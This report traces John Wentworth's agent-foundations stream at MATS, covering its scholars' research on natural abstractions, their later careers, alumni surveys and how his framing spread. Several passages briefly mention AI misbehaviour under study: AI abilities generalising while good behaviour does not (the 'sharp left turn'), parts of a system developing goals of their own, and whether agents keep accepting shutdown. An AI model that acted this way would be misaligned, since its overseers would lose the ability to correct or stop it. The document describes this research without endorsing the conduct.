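They trained two networks to sort pictures of frogs, planes and other things, then pushed the connection weights toward zero and deleted the weakest connections. They compared how the networks responded to handwritten digits, which were new to both. Networks that were the same inside should have responded identically. The trimmed networks did about as well as before on the original task but showed no clear sign of converging. A reader, Charlie Steiner, suggested this was because a network with spare neurons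 could slowly use them to build a second internal structure, switch to it and shut down the first without getting worse at any point. Park agreed that this could happen.

This result counts against an optimistic version of the natural abstraction idea, in which equally good networks must work in the same way. But the test was small, and similar responses to digits are only an indirect sign that networks work similarly inside.

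### Finding a person's goals in a world model

The four posts on other subjects are the two about training and two from August 2022 about alignment as a whole. One of these, "The Core of the Alignment Problem is...", holds off on proposing solutions to discuss the problem first. The AI Alignment Forum credits it to Wentworth's stream, along with "Finding Goals in the World Model" (2022), which does propose a solution.

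The proposal assumes that advanced AI will resemble EfficientZero, a game-playing system with separate parts for predicting what will happen and for searching through possible actions. As the predicting part learned about the world, it would also learn about the system's human operator. Researchers would extract the operator's goals from this knowledge and make the system search for actions that serve those goals.

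To work out the goals, the scholars used a measure from Vanessa Kosoy's work of how well someone pursues a given goal. It is based on the probability that a randomly chosen way of behaving would do better. If that probability is one in 1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, the person scores 10 bits for that goal.

A bad guess about a person's goals could still score well if it included every mistake as something they wanted. The scholars therefore also favoured simple goals. In the basic version of their formula, a goal's weight is proportional to 2^(g − K), where g is the score and K is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the goal.

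Suppose the goal "wants to lose weight" has a K of 20 and a g of 10 for a particular dieter. A longer description with an exception for every slice of cake might raise g to 13 but K to 25. The exponents are −10 and −12, so the simple goal gets four times the weight. Under the formula, eating cake counts as a lapse, and the dieter would probably agree. The scholars expected that the balance between simplicity and competence would need adjusting in practice.

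They built a working example with very small lists of possible goals and environments. They did not solve the hard part, finding a person inside a neural network's model of the world. One suggestion was to use natural abstractions to list the objects in the model. Another was to use Kosoy's theory, which handles the problem mathematically but can't yet be run on a real network. A reader wondered why the rest needed such precise mathematics, since researchers who could already recognize agents in the model could just look for the one that became active when the system was talking to the operator.

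The scholars added their later doubts to the post. One no longer expected systems like EfficientZero to lead to human-level AI. He also now thought the main danger was that parts of the system would develop goals of their own, a problem he had previously considered secondary. A season under Wentworth had brought him closer to the agenda of another mentor, Kosoy, and he now understood much better why Kosoy's theory was needed.

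### Abstraction research in other streams

Work on natural abstractions at MATS began before Wentworth became a mentor. LessWrong dates Callum McDougall's "The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence" to December 2021, during the first round under Hubinger.

The most widely read piece was *Natural Abstractions* (2023), the critical review by Lang, Jenner and Chan. Jenner wrote most of the text, Chan proved the telephone theorem, and Lang wrote most of the mathematical sections and proved a generalized form of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It isn't clear whose stream Lang was in.

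The original theorem is about how far people can summarize data. To estimate the centre and width of a bell curve, someone needs only the number of measurements, their sum and the sum of their squares, however many measurements there are. The theorem says that, under certain conditions, summaries of a fixed size keep everything relevant only for a special class of distributions called exponential families. Wentworth wanted to use a version of this to work out what form abstractions take. Lang's proof therefore contributed to the theory as well as checking it, which makes the review the clearest case of a MATS scholar adding to the mathematics of natural abstractions.

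"A Toy Model of Universality", by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, also provides evidence on whether networks converge on the same concepts. MATS lists it among the papers from its summer 2022 cohort. The paper's small networks learned to combine elements of a group, such as rotations of a shape. They all did this by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices, but different networks learned different representations. Knowing the task was therefore enough to predict the general method, but not which representations a network would learn.

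In the summer of 2024, Paul Rapoport worked on natural latents under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Rapoport had a doctorate in geometric group theory and, according to MATS, used computational tests and category theory, which studies how mathematical structures relate to one another. A computational test could, for instance, measure how far a candidate variable is from meeting the two conditions for a natural latent. MATS's profile of Rapoport lists no publication, and no title on LessWrong's MATS list contains "natural latent". Rapoport may have published the work elsewhere, but there is no sign yet that it advanced the theory.

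### A formal result from Kosoy's stream

Kosoy's stream in the winter of 2023–24 worked on quite different mathematics. Her programme concerns agents with limited computing power, so it matters how long an agent takes to learn about its environment. "Time complexity for deterministic string machines", which Kosoy wrote with Ali Cataltepe, one of that winter's scholars, is about environments described by automata, simple machines that move from one state to another as they read symbols.

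Existing methods take longer to learn an automaton the more states it has, even if there is a short description of what it does. For example, an automaton might have to recognize sequences of 0s and 1s in which the tenth symbol from the end is a 1. The sequence could end after any symbol, so the automaton has to store the last ten, which takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. Changing "tenth" to "twentieth" barely lengthens the description but raises the number of states to more than a million.

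Cataltepe and Kosoy defined a language for building automata from smaller pieces, so that the size of the description would better reflect the automaton's complexity. People can draw these constructions as boxes joined by strings, hence the name "string machines". A string machine can build other string machines while it runs, which lets it represent computations whose memory needs grow. They prove basic results about what one class of these machines can do and how long the machines take, and give conditions that guarantee a polynomial running time.

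The results are theorems with stated conditions, though they are a small part of a theory of learning agents, and Cataltepe and Kosoy call some of them elementary. None of the seven posts from Wentworth's stream contains a comparable theorem about abstraction or selection. The closest is the translation formula, which follows almost immediately from its assumption.

### Votes and citations

LessWrong's points are a rough measure of interest, since they add up readers' votes and give some readers' votes more weight.

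| Post from Wentworth's stream | Subject | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Translating between Latent Spaces* | Abstraction | 27 | 2 |
| Post on ideas that come naturally to people | Abstraction | 21 | 2 |
| Hänni | Abstraction | 51 | 0 |
| *Race Along Rashomon Ridge* | Training | 52 | 16 |
| *Broad Basins and Data Compression* | Training | 33 | 6 |
| *Finding Goals in the World Model* | Alignment proposal | 59 | 8 |
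| "The Core of the Alignment Problem is..." | Alignment in general | 76 | 10 |

The review by Lang, Jenner and Chan has 250 points, more than three times as many as any of these. The pattern is similar for infra-Bayesianism, the theory from Kosoy's agenda. A scholar's "mostly critical review" of it has 110 points on LessWrong, while three other MATS posts with the theory in their titles have 9, 16 and 31. This may be because readers find a review easier to follow than new mathematics.

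The sprint teams posted their work on a forum and received quick, sometimes insightful criticism, which suited projects that had taken a week or two. Forum posts can also attract academic attention. MATS counts 18 citations for "SolidGoldMagikarp", a 2023 forum post by two people from the summer 2022 cohort about strange words that made language models behave abnormally, compared with 144 for the paper on universality.

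MATS counts three citations for the string machines paper, compared with 449 for a paper from the same cohort on language models that prefer their own writing. Two other theoretical papers from that winter have two citations each. One is about whether agents that accept being shut down still do so in slightly different conditions, and the other is about what goes wrong when predictive models act as agents. Few people work on such questions, so the counts partly reflect the size of the field. They are also a poor guide to whether a result is correct or will matter later.

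## Where alumni went and what they founded

MATS hoped scholars would keep working on alignment after the program and eventually lead their own research. Eight people from the foundations streams have left enough of a public record to show what they did afterward. Seven studied under Wentworth and one under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

| Scholar | Foundations mentor | Next step | Latest known work |
|---|---|---|---|
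| Thomas Larsen | Wentworth, summer 2022; Soares, winter 2022–23 | MIRI | Forecasting at the AI Futures Project |
| Jeremy Gillen | Wentworth, summer 2022 | MIRI, from May 2023 | Independent research on ontology identification |
| Kaarel Hänni | Wentworth, winter 2022–23 | Cadenza Labs | Cadenza Labs (2023) |
| Walter Laurito | Wentworth, winter 2022–23 | Cadenza Labs | Cadenza Labs (2023) |
| Georgios Kaklamanos | Wentworth, winter 2022–23 | Cadenza Labs | Cadenza Labs (2023) |
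| Kay Kozaronek | Wentworth, winter 2022–23 | Cadenza Labs | AI Safety Connect |
| Nathaniel Monson | Wentworth, November–December 2022 | AI consulting | AI consulting |
| Paul Rapoport | Benson-Tilsen, summer 2024 | Several research programs | Research manager at MATS |

The alumni covered here are not a representative sample. About fifteen people built the game tree in Wentworth's first summer alone, and those who left the field are less likely to have a profile on an AI safety website. Monson, a mathematician who had taught at the University of Maryland, is a partial exception. *NathanielMonson CV* lists about two months with Wentworth, which matches the winter training course and not the research phase. By February 2023 he was a consultant, advising a client on how to prepare data for neural networks.

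### Thomas Larsen

Larsen's career is the best documented. According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he continued his MATS research at MIRI, left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and then became a researcher at the AI Futures Project. A shorter MATS profile adds that he helped write "AI 2027" there, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop. He is also a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. The Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen* describes him as a former AI safety researcher who also did contract work for OpenAI.

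Larsen estimates that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have alone. But his alternative was to study infra-Bayesianism, which is part of agent foundations, so MATS may have helped steer him from theory into policy advocacy and forecasting. He might have lost interest in the theory within a few months anyway.

### The team at MIRI

In 2023 at least three former MATS scholars joined a small team at MIRI. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a conversation about the team, with four of its six members taking part. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa started the team in September 2022. James Lucassen and Larsen came from MATS around January, and Gillen joined in May after working on a related project with Larsen. Gillen and Larsen had both been in Wentworth's stream and worked on the proposal for finding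 a person's goals in a world model.

Hebbar, who had been at MATS under Evan Hubinger, led the team, and Nate Soares mentored it. Soares says Hebbar asked for mentoring for himself and some friends, and that he was happy to provide money but not much of his time. They settled on about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Assuming five-day weeks, that averages more than three hours a week, which is more than most MATS mentors gave their scholars, but the team could spend five weeks on a mistake before Soares saw it.

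The team first tried to understand the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for the danger that an AI system's abilities will extend to new situations but its good behaviour will not. Later they studied idealized forms of reasoning that chooses actions based on their consequences. They usually worked on a problem for a few days or months, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it.

Gillen gave the example of trying to build a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He began with an agent whose beliefs formed a network of linked variables, so that it could replace one part of the network with a more detailed version and leave the goal attached to the rest. Barnett pointed out that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that required the agent to predict its own future planning, which raised further problems. Gillen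 came to understand better why MIRI had developed its earlier theories of self-reference, but he found nothing new to other people.

The members disagreed about whether the year had been worthwhile. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the results and went part-time in March because the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems. He thought people learning a skill should choose problems they can solve at least half the time, and the team was not close to that. He also regretted that nobody had more research experience, since several members had only done MATS. Gillen said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, though he agreed the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Barnett's view was between the two.

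Secrecy made it harder for the members to build a public record. Soares worried that his way of thinking could help companies build more capable AI, so members needed his approval to share his ideas outside the group. They could share their own ideas, but had trouble telling which ideas were entirely their own. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. He also said he would have left earlier if he had heard certain criticisms sooner. He eventually heard them from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

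They then went in different directions. Kwa wanted tractable, clearly stated problems, and named "abstractions" as an example of what he wanted to avoid. His page at the research organization FAR.AI lists two 2024 papers. One presents a set of networks with known internal workings for testing interpretability methods, and the other is about errors in the rewards used to train language models. Barnett wondered whether the technical problem was too hard and whether he should work on communication and politics instead. He is now on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, where he studies the uses and limits of AI evaluations. Hebbar was still pursuing an idea from June that he said he would never have had without Soares.

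Gillen made the opposite choice from Kwa. He thought the most confusing problems were the most valuable because so few people worked on them, and his main example was how to formalize abstractions. His forum profile, *Jeremy Gillen*, describes him as an independent researcher on ontology identification.

### Cadenza Labs

Cadenza Labs is the clearest case of an organization that grew out of Wentworth's stream. Its founders were the winter 2022–23 team of Hänni, Laurito, Kozaronek and Kaklamanos, who at first called themselves NotodAI Research. Laurito says the group began during the first part of that season's program. The team stayed together after the program ended.

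The Long-Term Future Fund supported the group from April to September 2023, and for the first half of that period its members were also in MATS's extension phase in London. In a request for more funding on Manifund, a crowdfunding website, they described themselves as an interpretability group that wanted to find the natural units of a neural network's computation, find important concepts inside networks without labelled examples, and understand more generally how language models think.

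The second aim came directly from their project at MATS. With EleutherAI, an open research group, they turned Collin Burns's method for finding truth without labels into a software library. EleutherAI's interest shifted toward methods that do use labels, so in September 2023 the team started its own version. It also spent months checking whether the method measured what they thought it did, a check Wentworth had made his trainees practice on other people's experiments. With a group of students, they began looking inside a game-playing network for its estimate of how good its situation was. Hänni had proposed that experiment in his post on finding concepts by their shape.

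The group's grant had ended. It had applied for another only at the end of October and didn't know when it would get an answer. The smaller amount it asked for would have paid four salaries for three months, and the larger would have supported five people for six months, with an office and computing. The group had published two blog posts, but most of its writing was still in draft, and it had received little feedback on its agenda.

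Kozaronek, one of the founders, has since moved on to AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats and AI safety specialists together around events such as the international AI summit in India, according to MATS's *Kay Kozaronek*. He credits MATS with giving him an entrepreneurial spirit, teaching him to raise funds and improving his research skills.

### Who still works on abstraction or agent foundations

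Of the seven scholars from Wentworth's stream, only Gillen is clearly still doing agent foundations research. Hänni, Laurito and Kaklamanos would also count if Cadenza's search for concepts is research on abstraction, but the latest information about their work at Cadenza is from 2023. Larsen, Kozaronek and Monson have moved to other work.

After working on natural latents at MATS, Rapoport took part in a project on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. The money came from ARIA, a British government research funder. MATS's *Lorxus Rapoport* also describes a project with about 30 scholars on agents that learn using infra-Bayesian reasoning. Rapoport now works at MATS as a research manager, helping other people with their projects.

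Alex Altair is the most visible former MATS scholar in the field, but it isn't clear whose stream he was in. He leads Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. One member lists natural latents and ontology identification among his interests, and another studies what structure and behaviour are shared by agents that some criterion selects. The group's collected output, *Our Writings*, includes an explanation of the Internal Model Principle, a result from control theory often summarized as the claim that a system regulating its environment by feedback must contain a model of that environment. The explanation suggests that the principle could count as a selection theorem.

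Dovetail therefore works on the questions Wentworth recommended to newcomers, but Altair's interest in them didn't come from MATS. Altair writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he had been doing independent research in the field since the beginning of 2022. Hubinger was the only MATS mentor then. Altair had also been a fellow at MIRI.

David Lorell, Wentworth's co-author on natural latents, would matter most to an estimate of the stream's effect on the theory, but he can't be counted as an alumnus because there is no clear evidence of how the two came to work together. An online survey of alignment research lists four people under *Natural Abstractions* (not the 2023 review of the same name): Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat. It estimates that the area employs the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. A single scholar who stayed would make a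 noticeable difference in an area this small, but none of the eight in the table is on the list.

It is too early to tell whether the newest streams will lead to careers in agent foundations. MATS lists recent projects by Richard Ngo's scholars on bargaining between a person's past and future selves, cooperation between agents that can prove things about one another, and neural circuits as products of evolution.

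### Founders from other streams

MATS often cites Apollo Research and Timaeus as organizations its alumni founded. Neither came from an agent foundations stream. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, was in Evan Hubinger's stream in winter 2022–23, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Jesse Hoogland, the director of Timaeus, was also in Hubinger's stream, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*. Hoogland became interested there in how AI systems develop during training, and helped organize two conferences that led to Timaeus's research agenda.

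On its page for that winter's cohort, MATS lists three notable alumni: Hobbhahn, Hoogland, and a co-author of papers on situational awareness in language models. Wentworth mentored scholars in the same cohort, but none of the three is known to have been among them. MATS also cites the organization Leap Labs, but does not name its founder's mentor in *Jessica Rumbelow*.

One organization on MATS's list, Simplex, does work closely related to abstraction. It belongs to Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, mentors in the autumn 2026 Theory track, who developed their approach separately from Wentworth's.

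The agent foundations alumni in the table started two organizations, the Center for AI Policy and Cadenza Labs. The Center for AI Policy did no research on abstraction. The organizations alumni started are a weak basis for comparing mentors, because a theorist needs little more than a salary and has less reason to start one than someone who needs engineers and computers.

Hobbhahn's explanation for Apollo may also apply to Cadenza. He says in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* that founders have to know and trust one another, and that MATS let people watch each other work before committing. If he is right, the shared office and the choice of colleagues could matter more to a new organization than the mentor's ideas.

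### The 2024 survey

MATS's figures for all its alumni look encouraging. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from late 2021 to summer 2023. These included every cohort for which the organizers had advertised Wentworth as a mentor. Of the 72 alumni who responded (46%), 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working to make AI more capable.

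The people who answered may have been doing better than those who didn't. At a response rate of 46%, the 72 respondents came from a group of about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not reply. About 56 of the respondents were doing alignment work. The share of all alumni doing alignment work could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were, to 90%, if all of them were.

A few people could also change the smaller figures. MATS first reported that 7% were working on capabilities, then found that its count included two people who had not finished the program in time. It removed them and two others who had answered late, in September 2024, leaving one person out of 72. Including the two late answers would have given three out of 74, or 4.1%.

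Even a perfect response rate would not show what MATS caused. Its applicants already wanted to work on alignment, and mentors chose those they thought most promising, so many might have entered the field anyway. One respondent expected that, without MATS, they would have done some agent foundations work later. A better test would be to check how many applicants who narrowly missed a place were doing alignment research two years later. That would have been difficult in 2022 because applicants had no common score.

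The survey also has no breakdown by mentor. If Wentworth's stream had ten alumni, and the five who replied had all moved from alignment to unrelated jobs, the combined share doing alignment work would have fallen only from 78% to 71%, and readers would have had no way to tell why. The categories don't separate agent foundations from other alignment research either. One anonymous respondent described their job as "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI, so at least one person from the early programs still worked in the field, but their mentor is unknown.

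"Independent research" can describe someone who chose it to follow their own ideas, or someone who is between jobs and living on a short grant. The difference matters a lot in agent foundations, where jobs are scarce. One respondent found short-term grants too stressful to go back to.

### The 2025 survey

MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Its online analysis covers 106 of them, all from people whose latest season was summer 2023 or later, so it leaves out alumni who took part only in Wentworth's first two cohorts. Ten of the 106 come from the summer 2023 cohort, across all its mentors.

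The table's employment figures are not believable. Across all cohorts, about 101 of the 106 people are listed at AI safety organizations and about 86 at frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced AI, so at least 81 would have to be in both categories. Some safety researchers do work at frontier labs, but the table lists 13 of the 15 people from the main summer 2025 program there, and that program had barely finished when MATS ran the survey. The analysis treats blank answers as "no", so missing data can't explain the high numbers.

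The written summary doesn't match the tables. In the tables, the lowest share of any cohort at AI safety organizations is 83%, but the summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. Alumni mentioned improved research or technical skill most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24), but the summary says they credited MATS with connections and a stronger résumé more often than with better skills. According to the analysis, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and their opinions about what MATS did for them don't measure its effect.

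MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. MATS added in a call for applications for summer 2026 that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. The 80% figure is broad enough that it could include Larsen's forecasts, Kozaronek's meetings with diplomats and Gillen's research on ontology identification.

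## Whether the cohorts spread one researcher's framing

Scholars who leave abstraction research may still believe in it. One might go into policy, for example, because Wentworth convinced them that the technical problem was too hard to solve in time. We therefore can't tell how far his framing spread from scholars' careers alone.

### Habits, vocabulary and beliefs

Wentworth's scholars could have picked up his research habits, his vocabulary or his belief that abstraction is the central problem in alignment, and each would leave different evidence.

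To show that a habit came from Wentworth, someone would have to find his scholars using it later, unprompted, and more often than similar researchers who never trained with him. The founders of Cadenza Labs are the best candidates because they spent months checking their method after MATS, but good experimenters check their measurements whether or not they have been influenced by Wentworth.

Vocabulary is easier to trace, because phrases like "selection theorem", "natural latent" and "retarget the search" come from his writing. Anyone who uses them has come across his ideas, but may not have met him or agree with him. Lang, Jenner and Chan used his terms throughout a critical review. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, also lists retargeting an AI's search as one aim of research on natural abstractions, though its compilers could have learned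 the phrase from a blog post.

A change in scholars' beliefs is the hardest to establish. A good test would be to ask scholars before they started, when they finished and a year later which problem in alignment most needed solving, and to ask the same of applicants who narrowly missed a place. If only the scholars' answers moved toward Wentworth's, the training probably had an effect, but this wouldn't show whether good arguments persuaded them or they deferred to him. MATS's published survey results cover jobs and skills, not opinions about alignment.

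### The argument from convergence

Wentworth thinks people who study alignment carefully might agree with him simply because he is right about where the difficulty lies. In *MATS Models*, he points out that Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant reached ontology identification by very different routes from his. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he dates this convergence to early 2022 and calls it a standard sign that a field is beginning to form a paradigm. His first MATS scholars started that June, so his MATS teaching can't explain the convergence.

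Suppose alignment has ten plausible central problems and each researcher picks one at random. The chance that three particular researchers all pick the same one is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1%. So if three researchers do agree, they probably have a common reason, and the simplest is that the problem really is central.

However, Wentworth chose his three examples after seeing where they ended up. With 21 researchers and ten problems, at least three researchers must share a problem. The calculation also assumes that the researchers don't influence one another, but all three men belonged to a small community that discussed its work on the same forums. The probability also depends on how broadly Wentworth defines the shared problem, which he describes as "abstraction, ontology identification, whatever you want to call it". If that description covers five of the ten problems, three random choices will all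 fall within it one time in eight.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on who agrees with him. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes abstraction as a "robust bottleneck", an obstacle on many different paths to alignment. For example, aligning an AI system by reading its internal workings would require knowing what a concept looks like inside it. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) says the same obstacle blocks progress on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. A scholar who agrees after working through these cases is not simply deferring to him.

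A person could accept that ontology identification is central and still reject the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his known disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky to that hypothesis. If it is roughly true, most human concepts have a reliable and fairly short translation into a powerful AI system's own terms. Yudkowsky thinks they don't, and Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that he is basically right.

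A reader of the 2025 update raised the narrower doubt that concepts such as love and humour may come naturally only to minds built like human ones. An AI system could then share people's concept of a gas without sharing the concepts their values depend on. Theorists also disagree about the main problems. A commenter on Wentworth's later criticism of the field noted that the lists of core problems he cited all differed, and that Christiano had published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. If careful thought reliably led to one central problem, these experts should agree more.

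### The argument from deference

The other explanation is that newcomers who spend a summer with a researcher they admire tend to adopt that researcher's opinions. Wentworth's entrance questions, the game tree, the "shoulder John" exercise and his influence over who continued could all have strengthened that tendency, especially in scholars like Larsen who arrived without firm views.

Deferring can be reasonable under those conditions, because a newcomer can't check in three months a research programme that its author has worked on for years, and may do best to trust someone with a good record. But if ten scholars agree with Wentworth because they trust him, their agreement adds hardly any evidence to his own opinion. Deference also works against the hope in MATS's 2022 theory of change that its many agendas wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

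Ryan Kidd, who helped run MATS, responded in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) to critics who thought that programs like MATS were growing the field too fast. One of their complaints was that scholars might defer to mentors and fail to examine important assumptions. Kidd replied that staff encouraged scholars to "own" their projects and to "download but don't defer" when learning a mentor's views. Wentworth had much the same aim for his "shoulder John" exercise.

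Kidd's more concrete safeguards included a research plan that each scholar had to submit one month into the in-person phase, naming the threat they were addressing and explaining how the project would help. Seminar speakers held opposing views. Scholars usually shared an office room with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix streams in housing and in discussion groups for the Alignment 201 course. From winter 2022–23, Scholar Support staff also helped with problems that scholars might not take to their mentors. A comment on *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* describes this as a way to keep support separate from evaluation.

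Kidd's only evidence that any of this worked is that several scholars switched mentors when their research interests diverged. Scholars could therefore leave a stream, but he doesn't say how many did or whose streams they left. The switches are also weak evidence about the scholars who stayed.

The safeguards had gaps as well. The plan was due halfway through an eight-week stay, and a scholar could fill it in with the mentor's own account of the threat. The first Wentworth cohort came too early for Scholar Support. Wentworth also put three people on one problem in one room, so they spent much of the working day with people pursuing the same agenda, whoever they lived with. The discussion groups soon changed form. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that talks on AI strategy replaced Alignment 201 the following winter.

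A few of Wentworth's scholars clearly thought for themselves. One moved toward Kosoy's agenda during the summer, and several told Wentworth that they had predicted his objection and still disagreed. People who simply agreed would have had less reason to write about it, so these cases don't show how common deference was.

### Where abstraction researchers came from

If the cohorts were the main way Wentworth's framing spread, their members should be prominent among the people now working on abstraction. A rough test is the *Natural Abstractions* entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which names four researchers and lists eight papers, posts and talks by 47 people.

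| Researchers | Work listed | Known route into the subject |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Natural latents | Independent research; MATS mentor |
| David Lorell | Natural latents | Unknown |
| Paul Colognese | None | Unknown |
| Sam Eisenstat | Condensation; factored space models | MIRI |
| Abram Demski | Post on condensation | MIRI; later a MATS mentor |
| Scott Garrabrant | Factored space models | MIRI |
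| Leon Lang | Factored space models | MATS scholar, stream unknown |
| Matthias Georg Mayer, Magdalena Wache, Holger Dell | Factored space models | Unknown |
| Fernando Rosas | Paper and talk on emergence and abstraction | Academic research |
| Minyoung Huh and three others | Platonic Representation Hypothesis | Machine learning research |
| Ilia Sucholutsky and 32 others | Representational alignment | Machine learning and cognitive science |

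None of the 48 people, counting Colognese, is known to have been in Wentworth's stream, and only Lang is known to have been a MATS scholar. But the total is misleading, because 33 of the names come from one paper. Without the last two rows and Wentworth himself, ten people remain. Four of them (Eisenstat, Demski, Garrabrant and Rosas) came by other routes, so Wentworth's stream could account for between zero and six of the ten.

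The survey's compilers say they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. Their estimate of one to ten full-time researchers is very loose, and Wentworth and Lorell alone exceed its lower end. The list also leaves out Jeremy Gillen, who came from Wentworth's stream and still works on ontology identification.

Eisenstat's theory of condensation is the closest on the list to natural latents. It treats concepts as a way of filing information, so that someone with a question about part of the world has to open only the relevant files. Suppose A, B and C are separate coin flips. One observation consists of A and C, and another consists of B and C. An efficient system puts C in a shared file and gives A and B a file each. Someone who needs the first observation then reads only the files for A and C.

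In this case the shared file is also a natural latent, because C can be determined from either observation and the two observations share no information beyond C. The theories differ when no natural latent exists, because one filing system can still be more efficient than another. Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, arrived at a theory very similar to Wentworth's, which fits the argument from convergence. But he worked in the same small community as Wentworth, so the two theories aren't fully independent evidence.

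The paper on factored space models is about cause and effect when some variables summarize others, as an average temperature summarizes many readings. Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Lang all worked on it, so at least one former MATS scholar collaborated with two MIRI researchers.

In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and his colleagues argue that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Rosas works on emergence, the study of how large-scale patterns arise from many small parts. Neither line of research depended on Wentworth's students. The survey places both under "natural abstractions", but a vision researcher might have filed Huh's paper under ways of comparing networks. The grouping may reflect the spread of Wentworth's framing as well as the convergence of the research.

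Lang is the only one of the three 2023 critics (Lang, Jenner and Chan) known to have been a MATS scholar, though Chan co-authored the universality paper from the summer 2022 cohort. If Lang was in Wentworth's stream, he is the best counterexample to the argument from deference. If he was in another stream, his review shows that scholars studied Wentworth's ideas closely without having him as a mentor.

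### Dovetail

MATS could also have spread the framing through Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, but of the five biographies in Dovetail's *Contributors*, only Altair's mentions MATS. Alfred Harwood became interested in agent foundations in January 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a separate research program. José Pedro Faustino first heard about AI safety at a camp for Brazilian students. Dalcy Ku had been an Atlas Fellow, and Daniel C's biography mentions no AI safety program.

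The group knows Wentworth's work. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, fellows organized their own reading sessions on his natural latents posts and the paper on factored space models. One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, has worked on extending the proof that general agents contain world models, and announced a talk on that work in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*.

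Dovetail treats the natural abstraction hypothesis as an open question. Its *Convergence of abstractions* asks how much choice people have over their concepts, given that they share the concept of a cat but can disagree about whether a colour is blue or green. It presents Wentworth's programme as one agenda for answering the question and recommends the review by Lang, Jenner and Chan as an overview, so newcomers who read the review will see criticisms of the theory as well as the theory itself. Dovetail's interests are also wider than Wentworth's. *Our research agenda* includes making the arguments for existential risk precise.

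Robert Adragna, a Dovetail fellow who had been reading LessWrong since becoming interested in AI safety in 2024, has asked what the natural abstraction hypothesis assumes about the world. He wants to know whether Huh's results are evidence for it and what an experiment to test it would look like. One difficulty is that people choose the photographs and text that networks learn from, so two networks might agree because people had already divided up the world for them. Adragna came to Wentworth's question through reading rather than through Wentworth's stream, and he doesn't take Wentworth's answer for granted.

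Dovetail now trains newcomers itself. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (2025) offered ten weeks of mathematical research under Harwood and Altair, with a possible extension to a year, funded by ARIA. The fellowship didn't come out of Wentworth's stream either, since Altair was in the field first.

### Public posts and conferences

Wentworth's own posts probably reached many more people than his scholars' posts did. His December 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment* has 333 points on LessWrong, while the seven known posts from his stream have 319 in total. He has also explained his plan in yearly posts and described natural abstractions on the AXRP podcast, so anyone could learn his vocabulary and why he thinks abstraction is central without applying to MATS.

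Kidd says that MATS advertised mainly through word of mouth, AI safety chat groups, job boards, LessWrong and a related forum. Many applicants had therefore probably read Wentworth before he taught them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the stream even for people who attended it. Comparing his scholars with people who had never heard of him would overstate the effect of the training.

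The theory also developed mostly outside the cohorts. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth says he and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. He lists no project by his MATS scholars among the foundations for future work, which include the telephone theorem, natural latents and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn.

Conferences are another route, though not entirely separate from MATS. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day meeting on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with about 35 places. David Udell had looked for "skeletons" in neural networks during the summer 2022 sprint. His case shows that a former participant can bring people into agent foundations without working on abstraction himself, an influence that a list of research papers would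 miss.

### Wentworth's 2024 postmortem

At the end of 2022, Wentworth wrote that his most important update of the year was probably that the field was gradually converging toward a paradigm. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) called the hope of such convergence "basically dead". He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thought they were choosing problems they could make progress on over problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

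He explains this partly with a story about two newcomers who go through MATS or a similar program. Alice spends a few months studying how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly decides that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces small but visible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him, and over time the field fills up with people like him.

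If this is right, the people who best understood Wentworth's view of the problem might be especially likely to leave technical research. Larsen's move from MIRI into policy somewhat resembles Alice's, though nobody has shown that he moved for the same reasons. Alumni could therefore widely accept Wentworth's framing even if few of them work on abstraction.

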